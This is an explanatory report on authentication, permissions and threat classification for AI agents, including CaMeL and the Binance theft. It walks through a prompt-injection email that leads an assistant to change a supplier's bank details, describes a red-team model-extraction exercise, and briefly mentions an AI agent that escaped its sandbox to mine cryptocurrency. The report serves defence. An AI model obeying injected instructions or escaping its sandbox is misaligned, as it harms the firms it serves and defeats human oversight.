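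OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a person give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. The application receives a piece of data called an access token and presents it with each request. OAuth works poorly for agents without changes. According to *AI Identity* (2026), firms either let the agent reuse the person's token, which amounts to impersonation, or give it a permanent key with broad access.

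An extension called token exchange avoids both:

1. The director signs in to the firm's authorisation server and agrees that the assistant may prepare payments. The server gives the assistant a token that names the director.
2. The assistant sends this token back to the server, together with a credential of its own.
3. The server checks both and issues a new signed token, with one field for the director and another for the assistant.
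4. The payment system checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers the request. It then records both names.

In step 3, the server must check that the first token names the assistant as its intended recipient. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) reports that the most common configuration mistake is to check that this token names the new token's destination instead.

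If the assistant passes work to a second agent, another exchange adds that agent's name, and the token lists the whole chain. But the list doesn't stop permissions from growing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can request, and receive, more permissions than the agent before it had. It proposes the rule Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ, where Kᵢ is the i-th agent's set of permissions. Under this rule, an assistant that can only read invoices could never create a helper that pays them.

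*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a formal proof that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every later agent. Its category for identity and delegation contains only two papers.

### Narrow and short-lived permissions

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST notes that developers often leave such tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a leak. A thief who finds a one-year key the day after it is issued can use it for another 364 days, but a ten-minute token would already have expired. A firm can also tie a token to a secret key that stays with the agent, as with the session tokens described earlier.

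Permissions can be limited to specific actions as well as to a period of time. Traditional tokens grant broad categories of permission, such as "payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows a token to specify a particular action, such as paying £1,200 to the account on file for one supplier. An assistant with only that token couldn't change the supplier's bank details, even if it received an email with instructions to do so.

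However, none of these checks will stop an injection if the token covers the action. The hijacked assistant presents a genuine token with the correct names, and the payment system carries out the request. The firm's delegation record then accurately shows who acted for whom, but not whether the director wanted this particular change.

For that, the system needs his approval. *AI Identity* describes a method called CIBA, in which the assistant sends its request to the identity provider, the service that manages logins. The provider sends a prompt to the director's registered phone and gives the assistant a token only if he approves. Because the approval doesn't pass through the assistant, a hijacked assistant can't approve its own request, but it could still describe the request misleadingly. SUDP, a protocol covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), ties the approval to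 a standardised description of the operation.

Tools need identities too. The previous section described a tool that supplied random facts, then changed its description and made an assistant leak messages. Under ETDI, another scheme in the same survey, the provider signs each version of a tool's definition and declares the permissions the tool needs, so a definition changed without notice would not match its signature.

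### Work on standards

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to demonstrate how existing standards can work for agents. Many of their questions to the public were basic, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

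The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the demonstration was still at the planning stage. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, as its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which replaces "AI" on the page.)

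Many of the parts already exist, at least as drafts:

| Standard or draft | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A cryptographic identity for each running program |
| OAuth token exchange | One token that names both the person and the agent |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission for a particular action |
| DPoP | Proof that whoever presents a token also holds its key |
| Transaction Tokens | Details of the original request, passed along a chain of agents |

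The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, relies on OAuth for authorisation. In guidance issued on 15 October, India's cyber response agency, CERT-In, recommended giving agents separate identities and limited privileges, according to Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026). It also recommended restricting where agents can send data and logging their important actions.

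### How websites recognise agents

The NIST project will begin with agents inside organisations, where the employer controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues at first exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, which public websites have to deal with.

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the name a program sends with each request, by its network address or by its behaviour, such as clicking faster than a person could. A hostile bot can copy a well-known crawler's name. Network addresses are harder to fake, and some operators publish theirs, but an address check can't identify an agent that runs in the user's browser. Its requests come from the user's computer and, if the user has logged in, from the user's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents often impersonate their users in this way and that the website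 can't tell.

Digital signatures are a more reliable way to identify an agent. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal developed through the IETF, an agent's operator publishes a public key on its website and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. A shop can then verify which company runs the agent and decide whether to admit it. The signature doesn't identify the customer or show that the customer approved a purchase.

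A hostile bot can leave its requests unsigned and pretend to be a person, so signatures work better for admitting known agents than for excluding bad ones. The FIDO Alliance is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is just as easy.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the email

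CaMeL is a design for agents that assumes some injections will fool the model. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the work by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that David C recommends. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts fit together. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice, CaMeL would work like this:

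1. The planning model sees the clerk's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, reads the amount, looks up the supplier's account in the firm's records and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the calls to tools.
3. When the program needs the amount, the interpreter passes the email to the second model. This model has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer as a value.
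4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, the values in it and their tags, and allows or denies it.

If the email contains the line "change our bank details", the line has no effect, because the program has no such step and the second model can't add one.

A fixed plan can still use values that an attacker has supplied. If the planning model had written a program that takes the account number from the invoice, an attacker could redirect the payment by putting his own number there, without changing any of the program's steps. The tag records that the number came from an outsider's email, so a policy requiring account numbers to come from the firm's own records would block the payment.

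Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the set of 97 office tasks described in the previous section. It completed 77% of the tasks with what they call provable security. An undefended system completed 84%, so the protection meant about seven fewer completed tasks. But an attacker can't get past CaMeL's interpreter by rewording an email or sending it repeatedly, as he can with a model that only resists most injections.

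The guarantee covers only what the policies forbid, and someone has to write those policies. A supplier can still inflate the amount on an invoice, and the second model can still return a false summary for the clerk to read. CaMeL also works poorly for some jobs. If the clerk says "do whatever this email asks", the planning model can't decide on the steps without reading the email.

Firms often use a sandbox, which restricts the files and network services that a program can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that a sandbox alone is too coarse, because an agent with permission to send email can still leak secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL's policies can block that message based on where its contents came from.

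According to the same paper, a weakness of CaMeL is that it writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, which makes it difficult to prove in advance how they will behave. *CaMeLoT*, a successor from September 2026, addresses this by adding temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. A firm could use such rules to require that no payment comes before an approval, or that every payment is eventually logged, and check a plan against them before running it.

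### Least privilege and human approval

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task. This is easy to do for software that runs the same job every night. An agent may take a different route to its goal each time, so a firm that grants too few permissions will keep interrupting it, while granting too many loses the protection. NIST adds that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access.

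The usual compromise is to let the agent ask a person when it needs more permissions. This works only if the person reads the request. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which users click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack on logins in which a thief who has the password sends the victim repeated approval requests until the victim accepts one.

NIST offers no measurements for agents, but older research on phones supports the concern. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. A clerk may take more care with her employer's money than those users took when installing apps for themselves, but she will also see far more prompts.

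If the assistant asks her 200 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to read, she will spend 50 minutes a day on approvals. If it asks only about new payees, changed bank details and payments above £1,000, she may have five requests to read, which takes just over a minute. The firm then has to use narrow permissions to make the other 195 actions safe without her approval.

Another option is for the clerk to approve a whole plan at once. NIST mentions that AI companies are developing such "flight plans". They would fit well with CaMeL, whose planning model writes the program before the email is opened, so an attacker could not have influenced the plan the clerk approves.

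Even someone who reads an approval prompt carefully can approve the wrong thing. If the prompt asks whether to update the supplier's bank details "as requested", the clerk may agree because she trusts the supplier. She needs to ring the supplier on a known number, as she would if the request had come to her directly. Agents can also ask users for passwords, which the Model Context Protocol warns developers against.

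### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. Binance published a preliminary report on 3 November. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) and *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) both summarise it.

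The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team was trying to install an AI coding tool. He clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then the attackers had learned his role and who his colleagues were.

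In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes and then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. According to Lee, Binance said its private keys did not leak. The attackers apparently didn't need to steal the keys, because they could get the signing service to use them.

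By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, though Makhana Mornings cautions that this money has not necessarily gone back to customers. Binance has promised to cover their losses. Its account is still subject to an independent review.

People disagree about how much AI mattered. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said in response to the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The day before Binance's report came out, Lee wrote that the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, since they had broken into such a well-defended exchange. That is weak evidence, because the methods Binance later described were mostly familiar.

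Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that what was new in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says "none of it required a model". The AI coding tool was only the engineer's reason for downloading Homebrew, and Binance had dealt with that infection by September, though in Landymore's headline employees' use of AI to write code is blamed.

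It is unclear from Constantin's account what the internal tool was allowed to do, and therefore how much it contributed to the attack. If it could reach the two developers' systems and the second engineer could not, it was a confused deputy, because it gave the attackers access they could not have got from his computer alone. If he could already reach those systems, the tool may only have saved the attackers time. Her account also doesn't mention a prompt injection. The attackers controlled his computer, so they may have typed their requests as if they were him.

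Without the AI tool, the attackers would have needed another way to reach the two developers, but they had already compromised an engineer's computer twice. The broad deployment permission would have been harder for them to replace. If Segal is right about it, a narrower permission might have kept the script from reaching the signing service even after the attackers had stolen the credentials.

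## How security agencies and standards bodies classify these threats

Whether the Binance theft was an AI attack depends partly on the definition of "AI attack". Security agencies and standards bodies write threat taxonomies, which define categories of attacks, so that people can answer such questions consistently. Developers can use a taxonomy as a checklist when designing a system, and agencies can use one to count incidents.

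Most of the schemes below work better as checklists than for counting incidents. Listing the same attack under several headings does little harm in a checklist, but totals will count some incidents twice and omit others unless each incident fits exactly one category.

### Four ways to divide attacks

Taxonomies mainly divide attacks in four ways. Each gives a different answer for the email that made the clerk's assistant change a supplier's bank details:

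| Division by | Answer for the hijacked assistant | Who can use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Both target and tool | A manager deciding which team should investigate |
| Attacker's aim | To make the payment records wrong | Someone assessing the harm |
| Stage of the system's life | Deployment | A project manager deciding when to run checks |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection | An engineer building a defence |

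Each of the four classifications has cases that don't fit neatly. A cloned voice is a tool when it deceives a bank clerk, but when it deceives the bank's voice authentication system, an AI system is also the target. Attackers poison training data during development, but the harm may appear only after deployment. Lists of techniques need constant revision because attackers keep inventing new ones.

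Classifying threats by the attacker's aim leaves out security problems that no attacker caused. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), describes an AI agent that broke out of its sandbox in 2025 to mine cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI

The most detailed official scheme is AI 100-2, which NIST published in March 2025. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify an attack by five things:

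1. The type of system: predictive AI, such as a spam filter, or generative AI, such as a chatbot.
2. The stage at which the attack takes place, mainly training or deployment.
3. The attacker's goal.
4. What the attacker can control or use, such as the training data or the documents a model reads.
5. How much the attacker knows about the system.

Attackers can have three goals against both types of system. An availability attack stops people from using the system, an integrity attack makes it produce what the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts restricted information. Attackers of generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's technical restrictions on what the system may produce.

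The email to the clerk's assistant is an integrity attack on a generative system during deployment. The attacker has "resource control" because he can change something the model will read. He needs no inside knowledge of the model. If the email had told the assistant to forward contracts, the same technique would have been a privacy attack.

The taxonomy gives each attack an identification number, but the numbers are a poor basis for statistics. Indirect prompt injection has one number, NISTAML.015, which appears under availability, integrity and privacy. Model poisoning, in which an attacker alters the model itself, has a different number under each of three headings. The text also uses .016 and .017, which are missing from the index. NIST has acknowledged an unspecified error on the first page of the index by Vassilev and colleagues and plans to deal with it in a future update.

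AI 100-2 covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It excludes break-ins to the computers that run a model, which it leaves to conventional security taxonomies. It also excludes faults that occur without an attacker, so it does not cover the cryptocurrency-mining agent. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary.

### NIST's report on synthetic content

AI 100-4, NIST's November 2024 report on synthetic content, mainly classifies defences. It separates provenance tracking from detection, but the two overlap. Adding a hidden watermark counts as provenance tracking, while looking for that watermark later counts as detection. The report mostly leaves aside a third group of defences, made up of education, regulation and market incentives.

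The report also divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption. Most of the measures it discusses apply to creation or consumption. This leaves a gap at publication, where platforms often remove signed records.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is not an official standard. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, list 16 companies that contributed to the latest phase of work, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and five banks. That phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies, and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones.

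ATLAS follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how hackers break into ordinary computer systems. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The May 2026 release contains 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the totals have probably grown.

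MITRE ATLAS takes fourteen of its sixteen tactics from ATT&CK and links them to their ATT&CK numbers. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker reaches the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on it. In a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's own testers used both against a model that allocated cloud resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The queries were model access, and building and studying the copy was attack staging.

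Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as a catalogue of attacks "targeting AI-enabled systems", but some entries also cover attacks on people. One ATLAS technique, reproduced as *Deepfake-Assisted Phishing* in MITRE D3FEND, the companion catalogue of defences, includes live phone calls in a cloned voice. Playing the same cloned voice to a bank's voice check falls under a different technique, *Evade AI Model*, which D3FEND defines to include deepfakes that get past biometric authentication.

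According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released in October, added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to ATT&CK. Analysts can therefore no longer assume that an attack involving AI belongs in ATLAS rather than ATT&CK.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community that publishes lists of the ten most important risks in various kinds of software. NCSC-IE cites OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and its 2026 list for agents. The first list starts with prompt injection and the second with goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do.

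OWASP's categories include both attacks and design mistakes. Prompt injection is an attack, while excessive agency is a developer's mistake of giving a model more permissions or independence than its job requires. An incident can easily involve both, so the lists are awkward for counting incidents, but they are useful to developers, who can at least correct the design mistakes.

The fixed length also makes the list hard to compare over time. When OWASP adds a risk to a list of ten, it has to drop or merge another, even if attackers are using the old one as much as before.

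### The Irish assessment

NCSC-IE wrote its assessment for Irish public bodies that use AI or plan to. It came out on 30 June 2026 alongside a set of security guidelines, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public-sector adoption* (2026). Both documents are official advice, but the assessment also describes laws that bind public bodies, such as the EU's AI Act and data protection rules.

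The agency began by reviewing standards, guidance and industry reports. It checked its design with GovCORE, a group of public-sector representatives, then surveyed the group, interviewed staff from some public bodies and wrote the assessment. It invited 77 people to take the survey, and 12 (16%) replied, from eight government departments and four agencies. Each respondent accounts for about eight percentage points in the results, and people already interested in AI security may have been more likely to reply.

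The survey is a reasonable way to learn what some public bodies worry about, but it can't show how common any attack is. It was also not the main source of the threat types, for which NCSC-IE cites the OWASP lists. There are nine:

- Prompt injection.
- Data poisoning, or corrupting the examples a model learns from.
- Model poisoning, or altering the model directly.
- Model inversion, or using a model's answers to reconstruct its training data.
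- Model extraction, or copying a model by querying it many times.
- Supply-chain attacks, which come through a supplier's software or data.
- Excessive agency.
- System prompt leakage, in which a model reveals its standing instructions.
- Unbounded consumption, in which a model uses so much computing power that the service becomes slow or expensive.

The assessment also names six groups of assets and pairs each with its main threats:

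| Assets | Main threats |
|---|---|
| Data | Data and model poisoning, model inversion, data manipulation, data theft |
| Identity and access management | Prompt injection, model extraction, excessive agency |
| IT infrastructure, including AI models | Stolen credentials, model inversion, model extraction, supply-chain weaknesses |
| AI agents | Manipulation through prompt injection or poisoned data, agent abuse, excessive agency |
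| Operational processes | System prompt leakage, data poisoning |
| Vendors | Model inversion, model extraction, supply-chain attacks |

Starting from assets is sensible for a public body, which probably knows what it owns better than who might attack it. But the two lists are inconsistent. The threats listed beside the assets include stolen credentials and data theft, which aren't among the nine threat types, and omit unbounded consumption, which is.

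The third division is by stage: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end-of-life. It helps managers remember risks they might forget, such as old training data left undeleted when a system is retired. It works less well for sorting incidents. The assessment lists supply-chain weaknesses and data poisoning as development risks, but its main examples of both are in the chapter on deployment. The supply-chain example is a North Korean campaign in which fake recruiters gave developers coding tasks that installed malicious software. The data-poisoning example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from Twitter users after its release in 2016.

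Some of the case studies had no attacker. The property company Zillow, for example, lost about $300 million when its pricing model failed to keep up with the housing market. NIST would leave this case out of AI 100-2, but NCSC-IE includes it as a failure to monitor a model in use.

### What the nine threat types leave out

None of the nine types covers synthetic media that outsiders use against staff, such as a phone call to a finance officer in a minister's cloned voice or an AI-written phishing email.

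The omission follows from the scope, since NCSC-IE set out to assess the risks of deploying AI, and a department can receive a cloned call even if it uses no AI. The agency also says its list is not exhaustive. But the people it surveyed seem to have been more worried about attacks from outside. The survey chart appears to show that 10 of the 12 were very concerned about AI-generated malware or phishing, the highest number for any of the nine risks. Only one seems to have been very concerned about prompt injection or jailbreaking.

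Respondents may worry more about phishing because they know it better, so their answers don't prove that it is the greater danger. Still, a department that used only the nine types as its checklist could secure its chatbot and never introduce a call-back rule for payments.

### Three incidents in five schemes

Three hypothetical incidents show where the classification schemes differ. In the first, a clerk pays £40,000 after a call in the director's cloned voice. In the second, a forger steals a camera's private key and uses it to sign an AI-generated photograph so that it passes as genuine. In the third, instructions in an email cause the clerk's AI assistant to redirect a supplier's payments.

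| Scheme | Cloned-voice payment fraud | Forged provenance signature | Agent hijacked by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | Usually outside the scheme | Outside, as a conventional attack | Indirect prompt injection, integrity |
| AI 100-4, by NIST | Fraud using synthetic content | Failure of signed metadata | Outside, as no synthetic content is needed |
| MITRE ATLAS | Generate Deepfakes, then Deepfake-Assisted Phishing | Generate Deepfakes for the picture, Credential Access for the key | Prompt injection |
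| OWASP lists | No category | No category | Prompt injection, excessive agency, goal hijacking |
| NCSC-IE | No threat type | No threat type | Prompt injection, excessive agency |

The cloned call usually falls outside AI 100-2 because NIST defines misuse as circumventing a system's restrictions. If the fraudster tricked a commercial cloning service into ignoring its restrictions, that step was a misuse attack. If he used an open model with no restrictions, he had nothing to circumvent, so the taxonomy doesn't cover the fraud, even though the clerk loses the same £40,000.

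ATLAS classifies the phone call best. MITRE D3FEND reproduces the technique for making the clone under the name *Generate Deepfakes*. An attacker can use the clone either to deceive people or to get past an identity check. An analyst can record making the clone as the first step and the phone call as the second.

The forged signature fits these classifications worst. AI 100-4 discusses how signing can fail, including through stolen keys and malicious software that shows the user one document while signing another, but it treats these as weaknesses of a defence and doesn't define them as types of attack. ATLAS has techniques for stealing the key and making the picture, but neither covers the false signature. The Irish assessment lists "weak lineage and provenance" as a risk, but this concerns the development of AI systems. If the forger had signed a staged photograph instead of a generated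 one, the incident would have involved no AI.

Four of the five schemes cover the hijacked agent, probably because they were written with attacks on models in mind, but it fits too many categories. "Prompt injection" emphasizes the model, which followed the wrong instructions, while "excessive agency" emphasizes the firm, which let an assistant that reads outsiders' email edit payment records.

### Who is responsible and what enters the count

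A category often determines which team or company has to act:

| Incident | Where it falls between categories | Who could have prevented it | Where it is likely to be counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice payment fraud | Fraud and AI security | The managers who set the payment rules | Fraud figures, and as AI-related only if someone notices the clone |
| Forged provenance signature | Key theft and synthetic media | The camera maker, which had to protect the key | Possibly only as a revoked certificate |
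| Agent hijacked by email | Model weakness and excessive permissions | The model's developer, the application's developer and the firm | As a security incident, a payment fraud or both |

Responsibility is hardest to assign when an agent is hijacked, because the model's developer can blame the permissions the firm granted and the firm can blame the model. The firm has the stronger duty to act, since it can remove a permission the same day, while no developer can yet promise a model that resists every prompt injection.

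Staff within the same bank may also see an incident differently. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) argue that fraud analysts see one part of an attack and cyber defenders another, which makes it harder to connect the signs. If the clerk's firm reports the hijacked assistant, the bank's fraud team may see an ordinary payment to a new account, while the firm's security team sees a strange email and no loss. MITRE (2026) released a separate catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework, in April 2026 to give both groups the same terms. It could suit the cloned call better than any of the five schemes, but it also adds another scheme under which analysts can file the same incident.

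Suppose a national agency learns of 100 cloned-voice frauds, 5 forged signatures on AI-generated pictures and 20 hijacked agents. Under the Irish threat types, it would count only the 20 hijackings as AI incidents. It would count the same 20 under AI 100-2 if none of the fraudsters had to bypass a restriction. Under the risks in AI 100-4, it would count the 105 frauds and forgeries. ATLAS could describe at least part of each of the 125 incidents, but an analyst who added up techniques would get 230, because each fraud and forgery would be listed under two techniques and each hijacking under one.

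The agency can avoid most of this confusion by giving each incident one record, with separate fields for AI's role, the technique, the target and the loss. Other agencies could then classify the same records under their own schemes and still count 125 incidents.

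## How agencies rank the threats and state how likely they are

Once an agency has sorted incidents into categories, it can rank the categories by number of incidents, harm done, or expected growth. These rankings often differ, so calling something "the top cyber threat" means little unless the agency says which measure it used.

### Counts, harm and expected change

ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, published its *Threat Landscape 2026* in September 2026. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) says the report covers 8,257 incidents from 2025. Of these, 51.3% were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which an attacker floods a website with traffic until visitors can't reach it. Unauthorised access came second, at 39.5%. Only 29.3% of all incidents had a financial motive, but ENISA judged that these did the most damage in the short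 term, particularly ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment.

The incident count is a poor measure of harm because a small incident can count as much as a large one. Political activists carried out much of the DDoS activity, and Pogorelec's figures imply that about half of the DDoS attacks hit public bodies. A ransomware attack on one Swedish IT supplier disrupted services for around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. If ENISA recorded it as one incident, it counts the same in the percentages as an activist DDoS attack that blocks a ministry's home page for an afternoon.

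The FBI's figures for 2025 show a similar gap for business email compromise, which made up about 2.5% of complaints but 15% of reported losses.

ENISA also collects its data mainly from open sources, which over-represents attacks that someone wants to publicise. Activists announce their DDoS attacks, while a firm that has paid a fraudster may prefer to say nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks of each kind, and 90% of the DDoS attacks but only 10% of the frauds become public. An agency that relies on public reports would count 900 DDoS attacks and 100 frauds, and conclude that DDoS attacks were nine times as common.

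A ranking by expected change can look very different. In November, Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported ENISA's view that AI is also shrinking the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. Kitson's *European cyber security watchdog* (2026) describes the agency's biennial assessment, which rated the threat level for 2025 and 2026 as "substantial" and pointed to AI and geopolitical tension. ENISA published its warning about AI within two months of a count led by an old method that doesn't need AI. The two are compatible because the count covers 2025 and the warning is largely about where attacks are heading.

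### Does AI write 80% of phishing emails?

ENISA's 2025 Threat Landscape report includes the much-repeated figure that "reportedly over 80%" of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*.

The word "reportedly" suggests that ENISA did not measure this itself. The figure probably comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells phishing training and email security. In March 2025 KnowBe4 reported signs of AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed, and its data covered the same months.

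The result depends heavily on how often the company's detector mistakes human writing for AI. If s is the true share of AI-assisted emails, d the share of those that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then:

share flagged = d × s + f × (1 − s)

If a detector catches 95% of AI-assisted emails and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a flagged share of 82.6% means that AI helped with about 86% of the emails. If it wrongly flags 60% of the others, the true share is about 65%. In the test on non-native writers' manuscripts, one public detector wrongly flagged 88.3% of the originals, and many phishing emails also come from people writing in a second language. A detector with that error rate could flag more than 80% of phishing emails even if no phisher used AI.

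The phrase "to some extent" is also a problem, because it could cover both an email that a model wrote entirely and one in which it only corrected the spelling. The sample included only emails that somebody had identified as phishing, so it provides no information about those that went unnoticed.

Even if the 80% figure were accurate, it would measure how many attackers use AI rather than how much it helps them. In the German university experiment, generic emails written by AI drew slightly fewer clicks than generic ones written by a person. Attackers may also be turning away from email. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the team that protects the EU's own institutions, reports that spear phishing by email fell from 41% to 31% of attempts to gain initial access, while phishing by telephone grew. Most phishing emails plausibly involve some AI now, but the 80% figure is poor evidence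 of how dangerous they are.

### The probability yardstick

Readers of forecasts interpret words such as "likely" in different ways, so British intelligence assessors use a probability yardstick, a fixed scale that ties each phrase to a percentage range. US intelligence agencies have a similar scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

| UK phrase | UK range | Nearest US phrase | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
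| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

An event that the UK's NCSC calls "unlikely" should happen about 30% of the time. An American reader could take the same word to mean anything from 20% to nearly 50%.

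On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned in a joint statement that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk over the coming months. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) paraphrases the judgement as "likely", which would mean 55–75% on the British scale and 55–80% on the American one. The statement was more definite about timing: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

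Journalists often lose the distinctions between these terms. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely", meaning a probability of 80–90%, that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, opens with the claim that the UK "will likely face" AI attacks on its infrastructure, which would mean 55–75% on the yardstick. The headline omits the uncertainty.

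The yardstick also covers only how likely something is, not how large. An agency can be almost certain that AI will increase the number of attacks without knowing whether the increase will be 2% or 200%. A forecast that doesn't give the size of the increase is easy to get right, so it is weak evidence of an agency's skill.

### Three rounds of British forecasts

The NCSC has assessed AI's effect on cyber attacks three times in under three years. In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* ranked the stages of an attack by how much AI would help with each over the following two years. Its scale runs from minimal uplift through moderate uplift and plain "uplift" to significant uplift:

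| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised criminals | Less skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
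| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Social engineering, meaning deception that gets people to act or reveal information, ranked highest. The NCSC expected that by 2025 people at every level of expertise would struggle to tell whether an email or a request to reset a password was genuine. One entry in the table, "realistic possibility of uplift", describes likelihood rather than size, so it can't be ranked above or below "minimal" or "moderate".

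By May 2025, when NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, its main concern had moved from attacks on people to attacks on software. The agency judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws in code or configuration.

The third round came in November 2026. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers current trends and the outlook to 2028, and the agency's annual review has a chapter on the same subject, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). Constantin (2026) sets out the review's main forecasts in *NCSC annual review*. The last column of this table gives the annual review's position.

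| Question | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead? | About two years | To 2027 | To 2028 |
| What will AI do to attacks overall? | Almost certainly increase their volume and impact | Almost certainly increase their frequency and intensity | Highly likely increase their speed, scale and efficiency |
| Old methods or new ones? | Better versions of old ones | Highly likely better versions of old ones | More likely better versions of old ones |
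| Which use of AI stands out? | Deceiving people | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Exploiting long-neglected flaws at scale |
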